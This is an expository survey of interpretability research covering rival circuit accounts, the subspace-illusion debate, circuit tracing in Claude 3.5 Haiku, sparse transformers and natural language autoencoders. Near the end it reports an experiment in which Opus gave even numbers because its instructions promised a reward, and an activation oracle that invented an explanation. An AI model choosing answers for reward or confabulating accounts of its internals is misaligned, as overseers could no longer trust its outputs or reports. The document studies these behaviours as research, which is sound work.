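Rival accounts can pass the same test even without elaborate maps between the levels. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate account. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. A network might check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it might check separately for the first without the second and the second without the first.

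Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps. Then they worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with perfect IIA. Both algorithms had such matches, 159 in total.

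Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches for whole algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, possibly because it left fewer neurons idle, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

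XOR is unusually easy for rival accounts to fit. It has only four combinations of inputs, so even with the noise that the researchers added, an account has few chances to be wrong. Removing the rest of the network is also a lenient test of a circuit. A circuit that passes can do the job alone, but in the intact network other neurons may contribute to the output or override the circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for excluding each part. They also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can list every candidate in a large language model, so it is unknown whether as many would pass there.

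### The clock and the pizza

In another case, the competing accounts describe two procedures that networks actually learn. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition, which is the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 + 3 = 1, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. The two networks they examined most closely both learned to place the numbers around circles, and both answered correctly.

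One network used a procedure called the clock. It treats each number as an angle, adds the two angles and reads off the number at the resulting angle. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, or one full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1.

The other network used a procedure called the pizza. It finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and checks which slice that point is in. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, as does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock face, so the slices towards 2 and 8 both mean "4".

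The pizza method can't determine the sum of two numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to no slice. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 5 + 11 is 4 and 1 + 7 is 8, but both pairs have the same midpoint. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close to it.

This weakness appears in the formulas for how strongly each procedure favours a candidate answer c, given inputs a and b:

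clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers, which is 30° on an ordinary clock face. Both formulas are highest when c is the correct sum, so the two procedures choose the same answer. But the extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as the inputs move apart, from 0.87 for 1 and 3 to zero for 5 and 11.

Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the networks apart by how strongly they favoured the right answer. They also restricted each network to one of its circles at a time. In the pizza network, the pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. This network was right 33% of the time with one circle and 91% of the time with three. Using several circles improves accuracy because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite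 on another.

A small difference in design determined which procedure a network learned. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, and attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a text, can do this multiplication. Networks with normal attention tended to learn the clock, while those with fixed attention tended to learn the pizza. Some networks between these two designs may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Only about a third of the one-layer networks in these experiments arranged the numbers in circles at all. Someone who found the clock in one network and assumed the next one used it too would often have been wrong.

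### Which accounts really conflict

Two accounts of one system can differ without competing. "The pizza network adds numbers modulo 59" and "it finds a halfway point and checks the slice" are both true of the same network, because one describes what it computes and the other describes how. Méloux and colleagues count two accounts as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but name different algorithms or different places in the network. By this standard, the clock and pizza accounts conflict when they describe the same circle in the same network.

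The clock and the pizza might still be two versions of something more general. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network use an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4 is 5. Since the modulus, 59, is prime, a network can't use exact remainders. Instead, one group of neurons responds to roughly every fourth number, other groups respond at other spacings, and together they single out the answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also relates the pizza networks to a more general structure, deriving their discs as flattened versions of a doughnut-shaped surface. If these proposals are right, the clock and the pizza agree at a higher level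 but still conflict at their own level, where they predict different things for inputs that are far apart.

A difference in where two accounts locate a variable is weaker evidence of conflict than a difference in algorithm. A network can store a variable twice, as in the earlier majority-vote example, and two accounts that locate it in different places are then both right. Some of the matches in the XOR networks may be duplicates of this kind, but accounts that propose different XOR algorithms do conflict unless the network runs both.

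Some rival high-level accounts may be impossible to tell apart by any experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. The choice between such accounts would matter little to a researcher who wanted to predict or control a network, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know what the network is really doing.

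### The subspace illusion

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a particular match is genuine. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a swap along a direction can change the output as predicted even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. They illustrated this with a network that copies a number x using three neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

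output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first neuron varies with x but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. The third appears to do the copying.

Now suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, and we swap along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally. These neurons sum to 1 for the base and 5 for the source, so the swap adds 2 to each. The three neurons now hold 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap worked by using the first neuron's variation to switch on the second neuron, which is zero on every real input, even though the direction seems to store x.

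Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the store. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. For comparison, they found another direction in the running total that all the layers add their results to. The table gives the share of the model's preference for the right name that each swap removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

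| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| A direction in the layer | 47% | 4% |
| The same direction, without the part that later steps ignore | 14% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the running total | 141% | 75% |
| The same direction, without the part that later steps ignore | 128% | 63% |

Removing a part that should have made no difference eliminated most of the first direction's effect, just as removing the first neuron would make the equal-weight direction in the toy network fail. The direction in the running total kept nearly all of its effect.

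Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this check also rejects good directions. In the toy network, raising the third neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the third neuron's direction has a part that doesn't affect the output. Without that part, swapping from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also pointed out that the network can be read as computing x − x + x, which copies x in two ways, so both directions support a valid account. They regard changing 4% of GPT-2's answers as a failure to find anything, since the model gets about 92% of these sentences right.

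The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that rotating the toy network's neurons makes the suspicious direction look like the faithful one, and that the distinction is artificial there. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model. They also defend the 47% figure, arguing that several components contribute to the choice of name and that three like this one could together reverse it. Their best evidence seems to be the result for the whole layer. If the layer normally carried the order of the names, replacing all of it should have weakened the preference for the right name, but the replacement slightly strengthened that preference. The layer could still carry two signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this would happen in layer after layer.

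### An account that is right only within its range

An account can also pass because it makes the same predictions as a rival on every input that occurs. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, describes a model in which one of two inputs causes the output and the other is irrelevant. If the two inputs are always equal, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. A high-level model that treats the wrong input as the cause can then meet the formal definition of causal abstraction, even though it will predict the wrong output for (0, 1).

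One reader replied that an account may hold for a narrow range of inputs, as long as it states the range, in this case "when the inputs are equal". The post's author accepts that this makes the predictions correct, but not the explanation, since the account still gives the wrong cause. Another reader pointed out more generally that, whatever inputs someone has tested, one can construct a model that behaves the same on all of them and differently on the next one. No test can rule this out without some assumption about how the model behaves on untested inputs.

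### Choosing among the accounts that pass

Limiting the map is the most direct answer to the non-linear representation dilemma. It helps to report how complex a map must be to produce a match, and whether the same map also works on an untrained network. For the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, an eight-layer map was already nearly perfect before training began, so its score is almost no evidence of what the model learned. Simpler maps succeeded only later in training, and the score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. This seems to favour the account found using rotations, but the researchers say they can't justify the intuition formally. Earlier work on probes didn't settle how to trade accuracy against complexity either.

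Held-out inputs can detect a map that has memorized its training pairs only if they differ from those pairs in whatever the map memorized. The flexible maps passed on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names. Testing outside the fitted range is stricter still, and it would immediately solve the puzzle of the two equal inputs. However, failing this test does not necessarily mean an account is wrong, because the network itself may rely on a shortcut that works only on familiar inputs. A correct account of that shortcut would also be limited to those inputs.

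Preferring simple accounts is of limited help. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question why an entirely different account should be rejected for having one more node. The clock algorithm is arguably simpler than the pizza algorithm, and more familiar, but it is the wrong account of the pizza network.

It is often more productive to look for an experiment in which the remaining rival accounts predict different results, as Hu and colleagues recommend. They suggest stating which operation a part is supposed to perform and predicting which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. They show how several interventions can together separate rival accounts, using an example from mice preparing to move. Activity in both halves of the brain predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity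 alone, the halves might back each other up, or each might depend on the other. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half in 2016, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mice had to move. The first result could have meant that each half restores itself, but the second suggests that the silenced half had recovered with help from the other.

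## Following a whole computation, and building networks whose program is known

A swap tests whether one internal state stores one variable. A language model's answer usually depends on a chain of such states, and researchers often can't guess the chain in advance. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, a way to look for the chain without starting from a high-level model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

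### From neurons to a graph

Each layer of a language model has an attention step and a block of neurons, and both add their results to a running total that later layers use. Ameisen and colleagues leave attention as it is and train a substitute for the neurons that is easier to interpret, called a cross-layer transcoder.

A transcoder has a dictionary of features like a sparse autoencoder's, but it reads the running total and predicts what the neurons will add to it. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads at one layer can contribute to the predictions for that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is

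ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer 1, D₁₃ holds the directions they write at layer 3, and so on. Training reduces the gap between each prediction and the neurons' real output, while a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each position.

Replacing the neurons with the transcoder produces a rough copy of the original model, called a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts that were very easy for the original or that it got wrong. Errors build up because each layer works from the flawed results of earlier layers.

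To study one prompt, they therefore correct the replacement. At each layer they add an error term, which is the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the neurons' real output. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on the others. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

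With attention held fixed, one feature's contribution to another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a weight. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature with strength 4 and weight 0.5, a "say a capital" feature with strength 3 and weight 1, and an error term that contributes 0.5. Its total input is 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5, of which 2 comes from "Texas". In an attribution graph, each contribution is an arrow, and the arrows lead from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer.

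Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the features that most influence the answer, directly or indirectly. It typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers label the remaining features, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and group those with the same role into supernodes. In one graph, the model was completing the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated the three as one because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym.

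At this stage the graph is a hypothesis. Researchers test it by suppressing or activating a supernode in the original model and checking whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer in the graph. The first identifies the state and then retrieves its capital. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The second is a memorized association, with direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

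If the intermediate step "Texas" affects the answer, replacing it with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and took the California features from it. On the original Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features in Haiku and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not explain this answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

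Suppressing other supernodes also had the expected effects:

| Suppressed supernode | Effect inside Haiku | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| "Capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, "Texas" hardly changes | "Austin" becomes less likely |
| "Say a capital" | "Say Austin" weakens | Words that are not capitals |

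These interventions are often stronger than anything in normal operation. Ameisen and colleagues found that setting a feature to zero often didn't change the answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its usual value. They also often had to activate features well above their typical strength. The Sacramento result is therefore good evidence that Haiku can reach its answer through a representation of the U.S. state, but it doesn't show how much that route and the shortcut each normally contribute to "Austin".

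The method can also turn up a mechanism that researchers weren't looking for. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme on reaching the last word. The researchers could change that word by suppressing these features and activating one for "green", but only when they intervened at the line break. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

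For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the total. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. These results support the division into two kinds of path better than they support the detailed account of the digits.

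### What the graph leaves out

Copying the attention patterns makes the arithmetic simple, but it hides why the model attended to one word and not another. For example, Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, where choice B is 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks the text after the correct choice. It does not show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because that step works through attention.

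Error terms have arrows leading out but none leading in, so tracing backward stops at them. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly everything active on the scrambled words was error, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

A graph also shows only active features, although an inactive one can be decisive. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are on by default, and familiar names switch them off. Explaining why the model invented an answer may depend on knowing why those features were inactive.

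Each graph also covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each "say 'during'" feature was active in only some contexts. Weights between features are the same for every prompt, so they might give a more general account. But many large weights connect features that are never active together, and so play no part in any answer.

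Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Failing to find a dangerous mechanism in a graph would therefore be weak evidence that the model has none.

### The network or its replacement

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an attribution graph directly explains the replacement model. It explains the original model only if the two work in the same way, which matching outputs can't establish. Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement to a laboratory animal that biologists study to learn about another species. The inference depends on a similarity that researchers often assume without testing.

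Intervening on the original model partly answers this objection. Haiku itself produced "Sacramento", and a graph that badly misrepresented Haiku would tend to predict effects that don't occur. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but note that the features being changed still belong to the transcoder. The experiment shows that changing certain directions has the predicted effect, but not whether Haiku divides its own computation into those directions.

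Some of the agreement is also automatic. In these experiments, the researchers fix the neurons' outputs up to a chosen layer and keep attention at its original values, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost bound to match the graph. The informative results are the effects further along the chain, especially the final answer.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs across 20 prompts by removing features one at a time and comparing the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the effects in the same order. When they made matching changes to the original model and its corrected replacement, the two responded similarly one layer later, but their responses increasingly differed over subsequent layers. So a graph is more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains of steps.

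Cross-layer transcoders may also be biased towards short chains. Suppose layer 1 of a network switches on A when the input contains a certain word, and layer 2 switches on B whenever A is on. A transcoder could use one feature for A and another for B. It could also use a single feature that detects the word and writes both A and B, which gives the same outputs at a lower penalty. A researcher who relied on the second version would expect B to stay on after removing A, but in the original network B would switch off.

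*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of error in a small logical network whose true circuit is known. The transcoders represented multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits while matching the network's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1, which made the graph easier to read but hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other along that path.

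For the Dallas prompt, this bias would favour the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so some of that connection might be a product of the transcoder. The route through Texas appeared despite the bias and also passed an intervention test, so it seems better supported.

Another response is to trace circuits through the model's own neurons instead of through a replacement. Arora, Wu and colleagues do this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and report that neurons describe the model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. This removes the doubt about whether the units belong to the model, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

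### Having language models label the graphs

Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* released a free library for producing these graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the original work. But labelling and grouping the features in one graph can take a researcher one to two hours.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model, GPT-5 mini, for this job. The model describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the words it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into supernodes and revises the result. A heavily pruned graph costs about five cents, and a graph with 585 features costs about 60 cents.

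Patel and colleagues tried this on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The graphs came from the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. GPT-5 mini produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed the relevant features, and the third graph had no relevant features. Strengthening these supernodes in Gemma raised the probability of the correct answer, and suppressing them lowered it.

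They also compared its groups with those of human annotators on 15 graphs. Another model read the description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, then had to pick the one feature that belonged to the supernode. It picked correctly 67% of the time with human groups, 81% with automatic groups of similar size and 22% with random groups. This test mainly measures whether a group is coherent. Language models wrote the descriptions of both features and groups, so a mistake shared by both would not lower the score.

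The two-step questions are also an easy test, because everyone knows what the middle step should be. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to recover the known structure. Human annotators also make mistakes on arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabeled a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" as "the sum ends in 5", because that was what followed it in the texts. They found the mistake only by plotting the feature over every two-digit sum, and such an exhaustive plot is impossible for something like refusal.

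Automatic labelling may be most useful for choosing which graphs to read. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a stronger model rate them for interest, and read the top ten themselves. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were already active, although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let Gemma keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River".

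### Compiling a program into weights

Nobody knows Haiku's full computation, so nobody can check how much of it a graph gets right. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, produces networks whose computation is known in advance, so descriptions of them can be checked. It takes a program that a person wrote in a language called RASP and compiles it into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. RASP's operations correspond to steps that a transformer can carry out.

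For example, a program can report, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. It marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to and including each position. For the input "a x x b", the marks are 0, 1, 1, 0 and the outputs are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the marking step into neurons and the averaging step into attention, and it gives each variable its own directions in the running total.

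The researcher therefore has something like the table that an ordinary compiler saves. She can run an interpretability method on the compiled network and check whether it finds the variables where Tracr put them. A method that fails is unlikely to do better on a trained network, where nothing keeps the variables apart. Success is less informative for the same reason. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that a Tracr network is readable because of how the compiler built it, not because of anything the network learned.

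### Training a network to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code in the usual way, except that they set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

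They tested the models on 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two continuations, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they froze every other part of the model at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with mostly non-zero weights) that predicted code equally well.

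The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

The circuit for closing lists resembles the program that reports the fraction of x's. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is above a threshold. This average measures nesting only for texts of similar length, because one opening bracket among five symbols gives the same average, 0.2, as two among ten.

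Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close one bracket instead of two. The whole model, not just the circuit, made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also got the sparse model to close two brackets on a flat list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. These results are unusually convincing because the account predicted errors on inputs that were not used to build it.

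The circuits are less convincing when the only evidence for them is that they can do the task alone. Gao and colleagues showed that removing a circuit badly damages performance, so the model needs those parts. But they acknowledge that freezing the rest of the model at its average activations is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits differ from the computations the full model performs. The same doubt applied to the circuits in the XOR networks.

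Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand took about a day. The researchers don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges, which translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, and the approach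 again relies on studying a more readable model in place of the network of interest.

### From weights back to a program

Reversing Tracr would mean recovering a program from trained weights. Friedman and colleagues made this easier in 2023 by restricting a transformer during training so that they could read a RASP-like program from the trained model. For networks without such restrictions, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim aimed more modestly for a short description of when each weight matters.

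They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate Python functions, each of which returned "true" at the places where the weight supposedly mattered. To test a function, they restored the weight only at those places and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

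Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.00, and removing the weight everywhere raises it to 2.10. If restoring the weight only where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.02, the recovery is 0.8 of the increase. Restoring it only where the function is false should recover little, since otherwise the function is false at some positions where the weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a recovery of at least 0.75 where the function is true and at most 0.25 elsewhere. They also rejected functions that were true at more than half of all positions.

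| Model | Non-zero weights with a description that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 0.4% |

The two story models give the most informative comparison because they share a design and training text. It suggests that sparsity itself makes single weights easier to describe. But even in the best case, 85% of the non-zero weights had no description that passed. The functions that passed describe where a weight matters but not what it contributes there, so even a complete set of them would not form a program that someone could run.

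## Programs that put internal states into words

Attribution graphs partly provide the translation between levels that Hofstadter asked for, but their features still need labelling and grouping. Several research groups have built programs that describe a network's internal states in ordinary English. It is hard to check whether these descriptions are true of the network, because language models can write fluently without any basis for what they write.

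### Labels for single units

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to label neurons in GPT-2 automatically. The model wrote each label from passages that activated the neuron, and the label's score depended on how well it predicted the neuron's activity in other passages. For example, the label "months of the year" predicts activity on "May" and "June" in "We met in May and married in June", and none on the other words. If the neuron is inactive on "June" and active on "married", the label scores badly. Heap and colleagues later used the same method in their tests of autoencoder latents.

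A label can score well by naming something that merely accompanies what the unit responds to, a weakness of the score that Bills and colleagues acknowledged and Šekrst and Geld stress. Suppose a neuron responds to accented letters, and all the test passages are in English or French. The label "French text" will predict the neuron's activity well on those passages but not on Spanish ones.

Labels also limit what a description can express, since they cover only the units someone has already picked out. Methods known as lenses are limited too, because they only rank the words in a model's vocabulary by how well each matches an activation. A lens may return "black" when the model is representing a black hole. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, address this by using the top-ranked words to generate candidate phrases, then scoring each phrase against the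 activation. They tested this on prompts that only hinted at a concept. With the better of two lenses, the right phrase was among the top ten entries for 55% of prompts, averaged over five models. When they added the right phrase to the candidates themselves, the figure was at least 80% for every model, so the main difficulty is generating the right phrase. The method also gives each phrase a direction in the activations, which let Gong and colleagues swap one concept for another. The models' answers then shifted towards the new concept.

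### Asking questions about an activation

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a language model to answer questions about activations, a method they called LatentQA. The training examples come from conversations in which the researchers induced part of the model's state and therefore know what it is. For example, they might instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics, save an activation from before it does so, and pair that activation with a question about what the assistant will discuss. Karvonen and colleagues extended the training to other tasks, such as classifying the original text and recovering its words, and called the resulting models activation oracles.

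An oracle lets a researcher ask exactly what she wants to know, but the question itself can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles and found that simply rewording the questions could raise or lower scores by ten points. In one case, they asked an oracle why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, and it invented a story about making a brand name memorable. The oracles' training data was narrow, which probably made such errors more common.

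Suppose a researcher asks an oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian, and the oracle answers yes. The answer may come from the activation, or only from how plausible the question made it sound. It is stronger evidence if a program keeps mentioning Russian without being asked about nationality. Oracles also depend on training examples with known answers, which don't exist for most of what a network represents.

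### A round trip through English

Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is English text. It needs neither questions nor known answers. Researchers at Anthropic presented the method in May 2026. Chalnev had independently developed a closely related one.

An NLA consists of two language models:

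- The verbalizer is a copy of the network under study. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation goes in at a point where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
- The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the passages without seeing the activation. A learned final step turns its own state at the end of the text into an estimate of the original activation.

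Training tries to minimize the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, rescaled to length 1, z is the text that the verbalizer writes for it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. Researchers usually report the variance explained, which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

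variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The loss does not require the text to be readable or related to what the activation represents. A verbalizer and a reconstructor could learn a code in which "teapot" stands for one direction and "seventeen" for another, and the reconstructor could then rebuild activations perfectly from nonsensical text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take two precautions against this.

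The first training stage is a warm start. The researchers cut off passages at random points and took the activation at the last word of each. Claude Opus 4.5 read the same passages and summarized what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point to predict the next word. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage alone, the reconstructions usually explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

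After the warm start, the two models train together. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to bring its estimates closer to the activations. The verbalizer can't learn like this because it chooses among separate words, and no small adjustment turns "rabbit" into a slightly better word. It learns by reinforcement instead. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, the reconstructor tries each one, and training makes the texts that worked best more likely. In simplified form, the verbalizer learns to maximize

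−‖h − R(z)‖² − β × (drift from the warm start)

The other precaution, the drift term, measures how far the verbalizer's word choices have moved since the warm start, and β sets its weight. The term keeps the text close to the style of the original summaries.

The NLAs in the study explained 60% to 80% of the variance. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, raising that share from 38% to 71% took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

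The warm start may affect more than style. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but produced explanations that differed in plausibility. Several descriptions can pass the same test, as with the rival accounts of the XOR networks.

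### Comparing explanations with other evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", this time using Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. At the line break, the NLA's explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Opus's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and about half the time the line ended in "mouse" or "house" as intended. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

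So the activation at the line break affects the rhyme, and the reconstructor can convert an edited explanation into an activation change that alters the plan. But the edit contained the word "mouse", and adding it might just make Opus more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, while its instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to one activation. Opus gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change. But the behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

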